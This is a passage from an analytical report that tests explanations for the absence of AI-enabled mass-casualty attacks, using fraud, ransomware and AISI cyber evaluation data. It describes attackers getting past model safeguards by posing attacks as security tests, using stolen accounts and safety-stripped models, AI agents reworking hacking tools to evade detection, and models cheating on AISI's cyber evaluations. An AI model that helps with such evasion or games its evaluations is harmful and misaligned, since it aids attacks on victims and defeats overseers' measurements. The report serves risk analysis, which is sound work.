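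The data also end too early to cover Kimi K3. The extended Cambridge data stop on 10 July 2026, just over two weeks before Moonshot published the model's weights, and the Dread data stop in January. The complaint that open-weight models are much worse than Claude was fair for most of the period studied. If safeguards are driving people to weaker models, reports of successful use should replace that complaint as better open-weight models spread. If members stop complaining about quality but novices still don't succeed, lack of skill becomes the better explanation.

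None of these studies looked for people who want to cause mass casualties. The researchers searched for words about AI on sites where most people want money or status among hackers, and someone planning an epidemic would gain nothing by building a reputation there. A lack of posts about biological weapons on such forums is therefore about equally likely whether ten people in the world want one or a thousand do. The same methods would work better on extremist channels, where researchers could search for people who say they asked a model about such a weapon and read what they say happened next.

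## Fraud compared with mass-casualty attacks

Fraudsters and would-be mass killers can use the same chatbots. If AI has increased fraud while misuse catastrophes have not happened, the reason must be a difference between the two crimes, such as how many people want to commit them or whether they require a laboratory. This argument assumes that AI has increased fraud, which official statistics support less firmly than one might expect.

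### Three sets of figures

In the United States, the public reported $20.9 billion in online crime losses to the FBI's Internet Crime Complaint Center (IC3) in 2025, 26% more than the year before (FBI, *2025 IC3 Annual Report*, 2026). UK Finance's *Annual Fraud Report 2026* (2026) gives British losses from the banks' own records. The EU's banking regulator, the EBA (2025), and the European Central Bank jointly publish fraud figures for the European Economic Area.

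| Year | United States, reported to the FBI | United Kingdom, bank records | European Economic Area, payment fraud |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | $4.2bn | £1.20bn | |
| 2021 | $6.9bn | £1.31bn | |
| 2022 | $10.3bn | £1.21bn | €3.4bn |
| 2023 | $12.5bn | £1.17bn | €3.5bn |
| 2024 | $16.6bn | £1.23bn | €4.2bn |
| 2025 | $20.9bn | £1.28bn | |

American fraud losses more than doubled between 2020 and 2022, too early for ChatGPT to have contributed much. They then took three years to double again, so whatever AI has added, the total has not grown faster than before.

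British losses in 2025 were only 6% higher than in 2022 and still below their 2021 peak. The two series count different things, but criminals can use the same models against victims in both countries, so AI alone can't explain why losses doubled in one and barely changed in the other. The European total rose by about a fifth in 2024, but Banque de France's *Joint EBA-ECB report on payment fraud* (2025) found that fraud stayed at about 0.002% of the value of all payments, so it grew roughly in line with payments.

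The kind of fraud has changed more than the amount. In Britain, losses from payments that victims were tricked into making rose by 19% in 2025, while losses from payments they never authorised fell by 5%. In Europe, manipulation of the payer accounted for more than half the value of fraudulent bank transfers in 2024, a share that had risen sharply in a year, according to Payment Expert (2025). Chatbots should be good at manipulating people through messages, which could explain the shift. But strong authentication has made stolen passwords less useful, which would also lead criminals to manipulate people instead.

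### How the FBI attributes losses to AI

The FBI linked 22,364 complaints and $893 million in losses to AI in 2025, or 2.2% of complaints and 4.3% of losses. It labels a complaint as AI-related if the complaint "contains a reference to artificial intelligence", whether or not an investigator has confirmed that AI was used.

The AI label can be wrong in both directions. Someone who sent money to a cloned voice without suspecting it would not mention AI, and the FBI says many victims don't realise how far AI may be involved. But someone who lost money in a bogus "AI trading" scheme might well mention AI, even if the fraudsters wrote every word by hand. Investment scams make up 71% of the AI-labelled losses, so this second error could be large.

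| Type of crime | Losses in 2023 | Losses in 2025 | AI-labelled losses in 2025 | AI share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Investment scams | $4.57bn | $8.65bn | $632m | 7.3% |
| Business email compromise | $2.95bn | $3.05bn | $30m | 1.0% |
| Fake technical support | $0.92bn | $2.13bn | $19m | 0.9% |
| Romance and confidence scams | $0.65bn | $0.93bn | $19m | 2.0% |
| Impersonation of government officials | $0.39bn | $0.80bn | $7m | 0.9% |
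| All reported crime | $12.5bn | $20.9bn | $893m | 4.3% |

Fake technical support and government impersonation scams both more than doubled in two years, but under 1% of their losses are labeled as involving AI. Business email compromise, in which a criminal poses as a manager or supplier to get a payment redirected, barely grew, although language models can write good emails in somebody else's style. In Britain, losses from fraudsters posing as chief executives, banks or the police fell to their lowest level in at least four years, even as voice cloning got better and cheaper.

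The FBI's three-year comparison has no row for AI, so it doesn't show how fast AI-labelled losses are growing. Even if all $893 million of those losses were new in 2025 and caused by AI, they would account for only about a fifth of that year's $4.3 billion increase. The true share could be higher only if many victims didn't notice that AI was used.

### Do AI scams work better?

An experiment can compare how often people fall for AI-written and human-written phishing emails, which complaints can't measure. *Evaluating Large Language Models' Capability to Launch Fully Automated Spear Phishing Campaigns* (Heiding, Lermen and colleagues, 2024) describes an experiment that sent phishing emails to 101 volunteers and counted how many clicked the link. Generic emails got 12% to click, and emails that human experts had tailored to each person got 54%. An AI tool that looked people up online and wrote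 the emails by itself also got 54%, and the same tool with a person checking its work got 56%.

With about 25 people in each group, the 95% interval around 54% runs from roughly 34% to 74%, so the AI could have been a good deal better or worse than the experts. Clicking a link also doesn't mean that someone would go on to pay. The study does show fairly convincingly that a machine can do tailored work that used to take a skilled person's time. Heiding and colleagues estimated that this could make large campaigns up to 50 times as profitable.

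For fraud, the uplift seems to come mostly from lower cost. An expert could already write the email, and AI lets someone send it to thousands of people. Amodei worries about a different kind of help, in which a model gives somebody an ability they didn't have.

Criminals do seem to be attempting more scams. BioCatch, which sells fraud detection to banks, saw scam attempts rise by 62% in 2025 at nine British financial institutions, according to its foreword to the UK Finance report. BioCatch profits from alarm about fraud and may have become better at spotting attempts. But if the figure is roughly right, attempts rose about three times as fast as the money lost to such scams. Fraud has its own bottlenecks, such as finding accounts to receive the money, and making messages easier to produce doesn't remove them.

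### Where fraud and mass killing differ

**Number of people.** British banks confirmed 4.06 million cases of fraud in 2025. Tech Against Terrorism has counted a little over 30 violent incidents worldwide that involved AI help. One fraudster can be behind thousands of cases, so the ratio of fraudsters to attackers is much smaller than the ratio of cases, but it is still very large.

Profit attracts people to fraud and also pays for software, accounts and staff. The gangs that run cryptocurrency investment scams from Southeast Asia use trafficked people as forced labour. Those scams took $7.2 billion from Americans in 2025. A criminal business can therefore grow without finding more people who want to commit fraud. Someone planning an epidemic has no revenue, and would have to find people who share the aim or deceive helpers about it, as the Soviet programme Biopreparat did with most of its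 scientists.

A fraudster doesn't have to meet anyone or make anything. Two-thirds of the British scams in which victims authorised the payment began online, and another 17% began by phone or text. Every biological attack needs physical work, and most novices in the 2025 laboratory trial failed at that work with or without AI.

Fraudsters can fail nearly all the time and still make money. In 2025, British banks stopped 70p of every £1 that criminals tried to take without the customer's authorisation, and the criminals still got £703 million. Suppose, with invented numbers, that one message in 10,000 brings in a payment and AI doubles that rate. Someone who sends 100,000 messages goes from ten victims to twenty, and will notice within days. Now suppose that an attempt at a mass-casualty attack has a 1% chance of success and AI doubles it to 2%. The chance of seeing no success in 50 attempts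 is 61% without AI and 36% with it, so 50 failures in a row would be only 1.7 times as likely if AI made no difference as if it doubled the chance of success.

AI could be helping fraudsters and mass-casualty attackers by the same proportion, but the effect would show up quickly in fraud and take decades to show up in mass killing, which complicates the comparison.

**Speed of feedback.** A thief knows within seconds whether a stolen card works. Quick feedback makes up for a mediocre model, because a fraudster who gets ten bad messages and one good one can keep the good one. A novice whose cells die may not learn why for weeks. Feedback can't explain everything about fraud, though. Investment and romance scams are slow, and victims can take years to realise and report what happened, yet these scams are among the types that reached record losses in Britain in 2025. They mainly require hours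 of conversation, which a chatbot can supply. Because victims report late, some of the losses banks recorded in 2025 also come from scams that began before good models existed.

**Strength of safeguards.** A scammer's message can be identical to one from an honest salesman or a lonely stranger, so a filter that reads only the request has little evidence to distinguish them. Developers can do more by watching accounts over time, and OpenAI has shut down scam networks this way. Anthropic's strictest classifiers cover biological weapons. Some fraud doesn't depend on chatbots. The FBI counted more than $5 million in losses from "distress" calls, in which criminals can imitate a relative's voice. Voice-cloning tools may have different safeguards from language models, or none.

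### What the comparison does to each explanation

Fraudsters and violent extremists already get usable help from mainstream models, so it is hard to argue that safeguards stop misuse in general, whatever the losses from fraud are. A narrower claim is that the strictest safeguards cover biology and work there. Fraud is almost no evidence for or against that claim, because it is about equally likely to flourish whether or not the biology classifiers work.

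The other three explanations all predict growth in fraud. Supporters of the not-yet explanation should also expect harms to appear in order of difficulty. Fraud would come first because it needs only passable text, which models could write in 2023.

The bottleneck and low-demand explanations predict the same order of frequency for these harms. Fraud is the most common, AI-assisted stabbings and bombings are much rarer, and no AI-assisted mass-casualty attack with a pathogen is known. Fraud is also the easiest of the three, attracts the most people, needs the least physical work and meets the weakest safeguards. Each of these differences would make fraud more common, so more or better data on fraud can't separate the explanations. Data on a crime that resembles fraud in one of these respects and a biological attack in another would help.

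| | For money | For a cause, or out of malice |
|---|---|---|
| **No physical work** | Online fraud | Propaganda, threats, destructive cyberattacks |
| **Physical work** | Illicit drug-making, card counterfeiting | Biological attack |

If the main limit is the number of willing people, AI should make a difference to the crimes in the "for money" column, including those that require physical work. If the main limit is physical work, AI should help with the crimes in the top row, whatever the motive.

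### Crimes for profit that need physical work

Making illegal drugs is the closest match to making a weapon. It takes equipment, some skill, and materials that governments control, and many people want the profits. It also predates AI. In the early 2000s, American police found thousands of small methamphetamine laboratories a year, many run by people with no chemistry training who had learned from acquaintances or written instructions. The number fell after legislators restricted sales of a key ingredient.

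The history of illicit drug-making counts against the strongest form of the bottleneck explanation, since ordinary people learned to do the chemistry well enough when it paid well. It also suggests that controls on materials can stop people when lack of knowledge does not. But the comparison is limited, because someone can still sell a weak, impure batch of a drug, whereas a virus that doesn't replicate is useless, and keeping cells alive is a different skill from running a chemical reaction.

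There seems to be no public count of drug makers who learned from a chatbot, so this test has yet to be run. Police could run it with the phones and computers they already seize from drug laboratories. Suppose, with invented numbers, that they would have a 50% chance of finding many novices taught by AI if demand is the main limit on AI-assisted crime, and a 10% chance if physical work is. Finding many would then favour the demand explanation by 5 to 1, while not finding many would favour the physical-work explanation by 1.8 to 1. The second ratio overstates the evidence, because novices could be scarce for other reasons. Established producers already sell drugs cheaply, so beginners have little to gain. Chatbots also refuse many questions about making drugs, so the best people to examine would be those who had used an open-weight model without safeguards.

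The data on bank card fraud are better. All card fraud is for money, but some of it requires the criminal to handle a physical card and some doesn't.

| Type of card fraud in the UK | Cases in 2022 | Cases in 2025 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Buying remotely with stolen card details | 2,221,026 | 3,196,962 | +44% |
| Using a lost or stolen card | 401,340 | 449,189 | +12% |
| Stealing a card in the post | 8,848 | 7,888 | −11% |
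| Making a counterfeit card | 19,594 | 18,477 | −6% |

Remote fraud grew much faster, as the bottleneck explanation would predict if AI were behind the growth, but the figures don't show that it was. Remote cases fell slightly in 2023, then rose by a third in 2024. UK Finance attributes much of the increase to criminals tricking people into revealing one-time passcodes, which they can do without AI. A better model also couldn't teach someone to steal a wallet. Counterfeiting does take some technique, but UK Finance credits chip cards for the long decline in cases, which have fallen by 83% since 2016, so this looks like another success for a physical control.

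Criminals can also pay someone else to do the physical part. In gold courier scams, a fraudster persuades the victim by phone or message to buy gold or withdraw cash, then sends a courier to collect it. The FBI received only about 725 complaints about these scams in 2025, but the losses came to $312 million, or about $430,000 per complaint. In a profitable crime, a physical step may therefore add an expense without preventing the crime. It is doubtful that this applies to weapons, because a courier needs no skill, while weapons work would need someone like a biologist, who would soon become suspicious.

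### Harm without profit or physical work

Many people hurt strangers online without making money from it. Complaints to the FBI about threats of violence rose from 1,360 in 2024 to 4,826 in 2025, and complaints about harassment and stalking rose from 11,672 to 21,557. About 2% of the threat complaints and 3.5% of the harassment complaints mentioned AI, compared with 2.2% of all complaints. So victims mention AI about as often when neither money nor physical work is involved as they do elsewhere. These numbers have the same weakness as the fraud figures, and the FBI does not say how many of the people making threats had a political or religious cause.

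The FBI is also investigating a group called 764, whose members coerce children into harming themselves on live video, and some of the children have died. The group is evidence against any version of the low-demand explanation in which people rarely do serious harm unless they gain from it. It is much weaker evidence against the version in this report, since wanting to torment individuals is not the same as wanting to kill thousands.

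Extremists' use of AI for propaganda fits the bottleneck explanation, because propaganda needs no physical work, but it fits low demand equally well. A better test would be an act that needs no physical work and that only someone who wanted mass harm would commit. A terrorist cyberattack meant to shut down hospitals or a power grid comes closest. No such attack has been confirmed, which is mild evidence for low demand, provided that models are already good enough at hacking to have made one feasible.

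## Cyberattacks and model capability

Researchers can measure how good models are at hacking, and security companies count hacking victims every month. Hacking also needs no laboratory. Researchers can therefore check whether harm rises as models improve, which nobody can do for biological weapons.

### What the curve should look like

On a graph of real harm against measured capability, each point would combine the capability of models at one date with the harm some months later, because attackers need time to get a new model and learn to use it, and victims need time to notice. With a lag of eight months, capability in February 2026 would go with harm in October 2026.

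The not-yet explanation predicts that harm from cyberattacks will stay flat while models are too weak to help, and then rise. If safeguards are what limits harm, it should track the capability of the models that attackers can actually use, which may be well behind the best ones. The low-demand explanation predicts that theft and spying will increase as models improve, because many people want money or secrets, but that attacks meant to destroy will remain rare.

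Under the bottleneck explanation, harm from cyberattacks could also rise, since they require no laboratory work. But hacking has slow steps of its own, such as persuading a victim to pay. If those steps limit the harm, break-ins should become much more common while the total amount victims pay rises little.

If the number of cyberattack victims stayed flat as models improved, that would be hard to interpret because defenders use AI too. For example, if models let attackers make three times as many attempts and help defenders cut the success rate by two-thirds, the number of victims stays the same even though AI has affected both attack and defense.

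### What models can do

AISI tests models on short tasks, such as finding and exploiting one weakness in a system, and estimates how long each would take a human expert. It then works out the length of task that a model completes 80% of the time, which was 16 minutes for Claude Sonnet 4.5. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (2026) estimates that this length doubled every 4.7 months from late 2024 to February 2026. In November 2025, AISI had estimated a doubling time of eight months. The newer estimate implies almost sixfold growth in a year, compared with not quite threefold under the older one.

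Claude Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 then did better than either trend predicted. AISI can't say by how much, because its longest task would take an expert 12 hours and Mythos Preview completed all six tasks of eight hours or more on every attempt. AISI got these results while tightly limiting how much text a model may process. Without the limit, the best models succeed so often that AISI can't calculate the length of task they can complete.

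The harder test is the 32-step attack on a simulated company network. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports that in April 2026 Mythos Preview became the first model to finish it, in 3 of 10 attempts. It completed 22 steps on average, and the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, completed 16. A month later a newer version of Mythos Preview finished in 6 of 10 attempts. GPT-5.5 finished in 3 of 10. With so few attempts, a gap at least as large as the one between the two Mythos Preview versions, in the newer one's favor, would occur nearly one time in five even if they were equally good. But the newer version was also the first model to finish a second simulated attack, which involves industrial control systems, and it did so in 3 of 10 attempts.

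These simulations are easier than real attacks. The model starts with access to the network, nobody defends it, and setting off an alarm has no consequences. AISI says it can't tell whether Mythos Preview could break into a well-defended system.

In July 2026 AISI reported that models had cheated in all of its cyber capability evaluations. It had already found that raising the limit on computing power changes how fast the best models seem to improve. AISI's scores therefore show that models' cyber capability is rising, but they are not a reliable measure of how much.

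### What the harm figures show

Ransomware gangs lock an organisation's files, steal its data, or both, and demand money. Many run a leak site, where they name victims and publish stolen data. Several security companies count the victims named on these sites.

| Period in 2026 | Check Point | NCC Group | Comparitech |
|---|---|---|---|
| July to September | 2,830 | | 2,627 |
| August | 1,042 | 1,073 | |
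| October | 1,063 | 1,049 | 1,040 |
| November | | | 1,122 |

Check Point and Comparitech each reported a record quarterly ransomware figure (Help Net Security, *Ransomware gangs keep multiplying, even as fewer victims pay*, 2026; Coker, *Q3 2026 Sets New Record for Ransomware Attacks*, 2026). *Ransomware Attacks Reach Record High for 2026* (Palmer, 2026) gives NCC Group's August count. NCC Group's October count was 23% higher than September's, and the firm linked the jump to AI that finds weaknesses quickly (Infosecurity Magazine, *Ransomware Attacks Surge 23% in October Following Record Quarter*, 2026). Comparitech's November total was its highest for any month (Infosecurity Magazine, *Ransomware Attacks Hit Record Monthly High in November*, 2026).

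The October totals are within about 2% of each other, but they aren't independent, since all three companies read the gangs' own sites. The companies also disagree about individual gangs. NCC Group attributes 133 victims that month to a new gang called n0n, whereas Check Point attributes 8% of its total to n0n, or about 85 victims.

For the capability test, the most useful comparison is with the year before. Check Point's October count of ransomware victims was 35% higher than in October 2025, according to @IT's *ランサムウェア被害は減るどころか過去最多 不正アクセスが相次ぐ影で1063件を記録* (2026). Capability on AISI's short tasks grew almost sixfold over a comparable year ending eight months earlier. The two wouldn't be expected to grow at the same rate, because a model that can handle a task six times as long doesn't give a gang six times as many victims. Still, if AI caused the whole increase in victims, each doubling of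 capability would have brought only about 12% more victims.

Leak-site counts also include unconfirmed claims and may include old cases. By early December, victims had confirmed only 74 of the 1,122 claims Comparitech counted, although victims often prefer to keep quiet. In July, a gang called DeadLock posted a batch of what seem to have been mostly old cases.

Gangs also have more reason to name victims who refuse to pay, so the count can rise simply because more victims refuse. This probably explains little of the 35%. Help Net Security cites two companies that track ransom payments. Chainalysis found that 28% of victims paid in 2025, the lowest share it had recorded, and Coveware says fewer than one in four incidents now ends in payment. If gangs list everyone who refuses, a fall in the share who pay from 28% to 25% would add about 4% to the count, and a fall to 20% would add only 11%.

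Ransom income has not clearly increased. The average payment fell by 45% from one quarter to the next, to just over $1 million. If the same share of victims paid, gangs would have needed 82% more victims to earn as much as before. But the median payment rose by 167%, to $400,000, so a typical paying victim paid more while the largest payments became smaller or rarer. The change over a single quarter is too noisy to show a trend.

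National figures are noisier still. The security company Cyble counted 8 ransomware attacks on Philippine organisations in 2024, 17 in 2025 and 42 in 2026 up to 9 November, according to the Daily Tribune's *Ransomware attacks in Philippines more than double in 2026* (2026). The count more than doubled in both years, and the first increase came mostly before anyone had reported an AI-run intrusion.

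Another possible measure of harm is how soon attackers exploit a software flaw. Cyble says that attacks now begin, on average, seven days before the software's maker releases a fix. That is alarming if typical, but a few flaws that attackers used in secret for months could produce the same average. Without an earlier average for comparison, the figure also doesn't show whether attacks are starting sooner. The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency keeps a public catalogue of flaws that attackers have exploited, but it counts flaws rather than victims, so a flaw used against one company adds as much to the total as a flaw used against ten thousand.

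None of these series separates attacks that used AI from those that didn't. In October 2026, CBS News' *AI linked to 84% of ransomware attacks, new report finds* reported a very high share, but a link to AI can mean anything from an email that a chatbot polished to a break-in that AI ran from start to finish.

### Break-ins run by AI

Case reports show what AI did more clearly than totals do. In mid-September 2025, Anthropic detected a spying operation, which it calls GTG-1002 and attributes to a Chinese state-sponsored group. It disclosed the case that November in *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025). According to The Hacker News' *Automated Cyber Espionage Campaign* (2025), the group used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, against about 30 technology companies, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies, and some of the break-ins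 succeeded.

Anthropic claimed that AI had done 80–90% of the work in a cyber espionage campaign. PC Gamer's *Anthropic reports the first 80-90% 'AI-orchestrated' cyber espionage campaign* reports that security specialists doubted this. According to *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026), Claude mapped the targets' systems, got in, collected passwords and keys, moved through the networks and packaged the data, while people set the direction and carried out the final download. The AI's share of the work is hard to express as a percentage, because the few decisions people made, such as whom to attack, may matter more than thousands of routine steps.

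Anthropic's September 2026 report covers later operations. The table gives the main ones, with Anthropic's labels.

| Who | What AI did | What people did | Damage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Russian spies (GTG-20006) | Built and repaired hacking tools, ran phishing, sorted stolen data | Chose each target, adjusted the workflows | Over 20 organisations targeted, more than 300,000 identity records taken from one |
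| Suspected affiliates of the ShinyHunters gang (GTG-50014) | Nearly all the work in one theft of access keys | Set general goals, made the extortion demands | Data from about 200 customers of one software provider, over a terabyte from another firm |
| Chinese-speaking group, including two undergraduates (GTG-10007) | Searched for unknown software flaws around the clock, scouted targets | Directed the break-ins | About 50 organisations targeted, bulk student data and citizen records taken |
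| Russian-speaking criminal (GTG-50020) | Tested many targets in parallel | Chose targets, demanded payment | 26 gigabytes from one victim, $1.5–2.5 million sought |
| One French-speaking activist (GTG-50029) | Scouted targets, wrote tools, checked findings | Picked political targets, published the data | Inside at least 14 of 42 targets |

By the spring of 2026, a French-speaking activist working alone with stolen access to AI models was using methods that had first come to light in a Chinese state operation in September 2025. Anthropic says that none of the operations relied on a technique defenders had never seen. The attackers used stolen passwords, unpatched equipment and phishing, and AI changed how much labour they needed.

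Anthropic also distinguishes how independently a model works from how much harm results. In several of the most serious thefts, a person directed every step of the operation. If that is right, better models should mostly increase the number of victims each attacker can handle, with less effect on the damage each victim suffers.

On 13 November 2026, the FBI warned about ARTEX, a tool that connects to almost any language model and uses it to run a break-in. A Chinese engineer published the tool in August. *FBI flash alert says Artex tool automating cyberattacks at ‘machine speed’* (Greig, 2026) reports that some attackers went from choosing a target to gaining high-level access in under three hours. The FBI says the tool lets people with minimal technical skill attack several targets at once.

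According to The Vanguard USA's *FBI Warns ARTEX AI Agents Automate Cyberattacks* (2026), attackers used ARTEX to steal the personal data of about 67,000 people from South Korean financial institutions and to reach more than 2,250 customers of a backup service. The security company CrowdStrike said a Chinese group used ARTEX to breach about 140 targets in 11 days. These are large numbers of victims for a three-month-old tool, though the FBI does not say how many lost anything important.

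A string of American outages began the day before the FBI's warning. Microsoft's office software went down, then the aviation authority stopped flights for hours, and then several banks had trouble. Stanton (2026) writes in *What is ARTEX?* that officials had not linked any of these outages to the tool. Some people will assume a cyberattack whenever important systems fail at the same time, so a record of harm over time built from news reports would have included outages with other causes.

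Break-ins by laboratories' own agents belong outside the series too, because nobody intended them.

Anthropic has also tried to score the risk that individual attackers pose. Guru and colleagues graded 832 accounts that the company had banned for hacking and whose activity they knew in enough detail. In the first half of the year from March 2025, 33% scored medium or higher, and in the second half 56% did. This increase is not clear evidence that harm rises with capability, because a better model raises the score by itself. Up to 35 of the 100 points are for how much the model can help with the requested harm, and only up to 30 are for impact, including potential impact. Better detection may also have contributed to the increase, as the researchers acknowledge.

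### Restricted models

Anthropic did not put Mythos Preview on general sale. Tom Quinn of the technology site Digit reports that the company suggested the model was too dangerous for public release and that controlling it would take a coalition of large technology companies. On its most capable models, Anthropic also blocks requests for things like ransomware as they come in, and offers a verification programme for defenders whose work resembles an attack.

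Restricting access is a safeguard, and it makes the test harder to interpret because AISI measures models that most attackers can't use. All the hacking cases in the September report involved Anthropic's Haiku, Sonnet and Opus models, and the company found no malicious hacking with its stronger Mythos or Fable models. The horizontal axis should show the capability of the best model that attackers could get. In spring 2026, that was closer to the 16 steps of Opus 4.6 than the 22 of Mythos Preview.

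The case of the Russian-speaking criminal in the table is some evidence that the restriction works. After stealing AI access from one company, this person attacked roughly 30 AI companies in about four days, hoping to reach a Claude model that Anthropic had not yet released. More than a dozen approaches all failed. But this was only one persistent thief, and Anthropic would not necessarily know about a thief who succeeded quietly.

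Other attackers used whatever models they could get. The FBI found that people running ARTEX mostly connected it to cheap models from the Chinese company DeepSeek, partly because these showed no visible safeguards when users described an attack as a security test. Freedom Bunker's *Hackers Just Exposed Some Of JPMorgan’s Richest Customers* (2026) reports that in September the security company SOCRadar found one of n0n's servers exposed, with an AI agent set up to use 154 models, some of them stripped of their safety training. This is a criminal example of the switching between models that the open-weight test depends on, although the gang did not have to be refused first because it already had many models available.

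In 2026 AISI found leading open-weight models four to seven months behind closed ones on its cyber tests. If that gap holds, an open-weight model matching Mythos Preview was due between August and November 2026. Even if it came out in August, attackers would have had only a few months to adopt it before the latest figures above. If restricted access has been holding harm down, the number of victims should grow faster in 2027 than it did in 2026. If an open-weight model finishes the 32-step attack as often as Mythos Preview did and a year passes without faster growth, that would count against the safeguard explanation, at least for hacking.

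### Has harm risen with capability?

The number of break-ins has very probably risen with capability, and AI has probably caused some of the increase. Attackers have used AI to run intrusions that would previously have taken a team, and new tools have spread the method within months. The gang n0n, which relies heavily on AI, would account for about 85 of the 276 extra victims that Check Point counted in October compared with a year earlier, or nearly a third. That share overstates AI's effect if the gang's members would otherwise have robbed companies under another name. NCC Group warns that the new gangs may include experienced criminals and that setting up a new brand is easy.

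The damage per break-in has not visibly risen. By late October, n0n had spent about $7,200 on AI services, or roughly $78 for each of its 93 listed victims, and had demanded $283.7 million in total. SOCRadar checked 55 of its payment addresses and found no payments. If each address belonged to a different victim and one victim in twenty had paid, the chance of finding no payments would have been only 6%. However, some victims had had only days to decide, and the gang may have other addresses. When n0n published the data it had taken from suppliers of Visa, Mastercard and JPMorgan Chase, it seemed to be marketing and contact details, according to TechRadar's *Mastercard and Visa data leaked in breach*. AI had helped the gang find many victims, but the gang still had little data that they would pay to keep private.

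This ordinary bottleneck limits criminals who want money but wouldn't stop someone who wanted to do damage, since an attack disables a hospital's systems whether or not anybody pays.

Defenders' use of AI might be hiding a larger effect. Check Point also estimates that the average organisation faced 2,550 attacks a week in October 2026, 32% more than a year earlier. Listed ransomware victims grew by 35%, so attempts and successes grew at nearly the same rate. The comparison is rough because most attempts have nothing to do with ransomware, but it suggests that attackers have not become much more successful per attempt. We would expect this whether AI had helped both sides equally or had mainly helped attackers to try more often.

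Data on victims' size could help tell these explanations apart. If defenders' AI is holding harm down, victims should increasingly be organisations that can't afford it, such as small firms and local governments. Otherwise, the mix of victims should stay about the same. Insurers and the companies that clean up after attacks probably have this data.

The attackers in the documented cases were after money, secrets or the exposure of political opponents, and none seems to have wanted destruction. The ShinyHunters affiliates claimed they could remotely control electric-car chargers in the homes of an energy company's customers, and Anthropic describes no attempt to use that control for anything but extortion. This evidence fits low demand for mass harm better than the other explanations, though five operations and one tool are a small sample, and most of the attackers got into office systems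 rather than power stations.

### How far this carries over to biology

Rising harm from cyberattacks barely helps distinguish the explanations for why there has been no biological catastrophe. Hacking should increase if laboratory work is the barrier in biology, because hacking doesn't require any, but it should also increase if models were too weak until recently. Flat cyber harm would have been more informative, because it would have suggested that high test scores don't lead to misuse even when a model can do the whole job. That would be a reason to discount high scores in biology as well.

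In hacking, the model does the work itself. The Russian spies' AI agents checked whether security software had detected their tools and, if so, changed the tools until they went undetected. A mistake set them back minutes. In a laboratory, a model can only give advice, and mistakes take far longer to show. The speed at which AI-run hacking spread in 2026 is therefore a poor guide to how fast biological misuse would spread, even with equally capable models.

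The methods attackers used to get access to models probably carry over better to weapons. Attackers hid their purpose, used stolen accounts and kept several models ready, and somebody seeking a weapon could do the same. Stolen accounts would help that person less than they help a hacker. They hide who is asking, which makes bans and tip-offs to the police harder, but a filter that screens the request itself still works unless the account's owner has permission to bypass it.

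The hacking record is also a reasonable guide to the parts of biological work done on a computer. In the 2025 laboratory trial, nearly half of the cloning failures among people with AI came at the planning step, and models that can plan and correct a 32-step network attack may well prevent such failures. Hacking has no equivalent of the hands-on laboratory work, where other participants failed despite having a workable plan.

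## Explanations that resist testing

Better data would improve most of the tests described so far, but it can't refute an explanation if supporters can reinterpret every result to fit it. People can defend all four explanations this way.

### Three failings

Some claims about AI misuse are consistent with any outcome. In Harvard Gazette's *Is it already too late to reduce catastrophic AI risk?* (2026), Stephen Casper, a computer scientist and co-author of the Belfer Center's pre-mortem, says of a major AI-enabled attack that "something's eventually going to happen". He may well be right, but he gives no date, so no number of years without such an attack could show that he is wrong. Sceptics make claims like this too. According to *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Terrorism*, from the Washington think-tank CSIS, AI's effect on terrorism is likely to be "cumulative rather than revolutionary".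 Ten more stabbings planned with a chatbot would fit that forecast, but so would a catastrophe if people saw it as the sum of many small gains. Adding a date and a measurement would make both claims testable.

Other claims are testable, but outsiders don't have the data. For example, much of the evidence on whether AI companies turned away many sincere would-be attackers in 2026 is in the companies' own records. Rewording the claim wouldn't help, because outsiders don't have access to those records.

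Other claims concern events too rare to test by counting them. Righetti models a rise in the yearly chance of a lone-attacker epidemic from 0.15% to 1.0%, which he equates with 12,000 additional expected deaths a year. That implies an average of about 1.4 million deaths per epidemic. Because such epidemics would be so rare, almost every year would have no deaths from them, whether he is right or wrong. Wording the claim better or having full access to company records would not change this, so researchers have to measure the steps that lead to an epidemic instead.

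A single explanation can have all three problems, such as the claim that fear of the police keeps a handful of would-be bioterrorists from ever using a chatbot. Such people are rare, they leave no record, and no evidence could count against the claim unless its proponent says what would happen without that fear.

### Inferring risk from the past

Because catastrophes are rare, people tend to believe that nothing worse can happen than what has already happened. *Dark Speculation* (Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues, 2025) calls this the Lucretius problem, a term from the writer Nassim Taleb.

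They distinguish catastrophes that people have observed, ones that people have imagined but not seen, and ones that nobody has thought of. In their model, catastrophes arrive at random at some average rate, and each causes a loss of random size, so the expected yearly loss is the rate multiplied by the average loss per catastrophe. An analyst who relies on history estimates the rate by dividing the number of events by the number of years. For AI misuse catastrophes since ChatGPT's release, that is zero events in four years, which gives an estimated rate of zero.

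Carpenter and colleagues allow that this analyst may still notice some share π of the imagined risk. The analyst's estimate then falls short by

(1 − π) × λ × ξ

where λ is the yearly rate of the imagined catastrophe and ξ its average loss. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an attack happens once in 100 years and kills 50,000 people. The expected loss is 500 deaths a year. An analyst who notices a fifth of that risk counts 100 of them and misses 400.

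The formula measures the shortfall against the speculators' own estimate, so it doesn't show that an analyst who ignores an imagined attack underestimates the true risk. Leaving a positive number out of a sum always makes the total smaller, but if the attack is in fact impossible, the analyst was right to ignore it.

Carpenter and colleagues consider the opposite danger, that anxious people will imagine a disaster, overrate its probability and lead a regulator to ban or delay AI for no good reason. They propose that one group write detailed scenarios and a different group, made up of insurance underwriters, estimate how likely each one is and what it would cost. The underwriters can then give a vivid scenario a probability close to zero. US law already requires something similar of insurers, who have had to estimate their losses from a radioactive car bomb in Atlanta, an attack that has never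 happened.

Even with the jobs separated, imagined losses are not checked against reality. The model treats the underwriters' errors as random and averaging out to zero, so they add noise to the estimates but not bias. That assumption is generous, because underwriters who have all read the same alarming scenario may well err in the same direction.

The detailed scenario is the part of the method that helps with the four explanations. It sets out an attack step by step, showing where an attacker could fail, and researchers can test several of those steps without waiting for an attack. The scenario can't show which step is stopping people now. Carpenter and colleagues' argument therefore counts against treating four years without a catastrophe as proof that the danger is small, but it doesn't favour any of the four explanations.

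### How supporters can explain away contrary evidence

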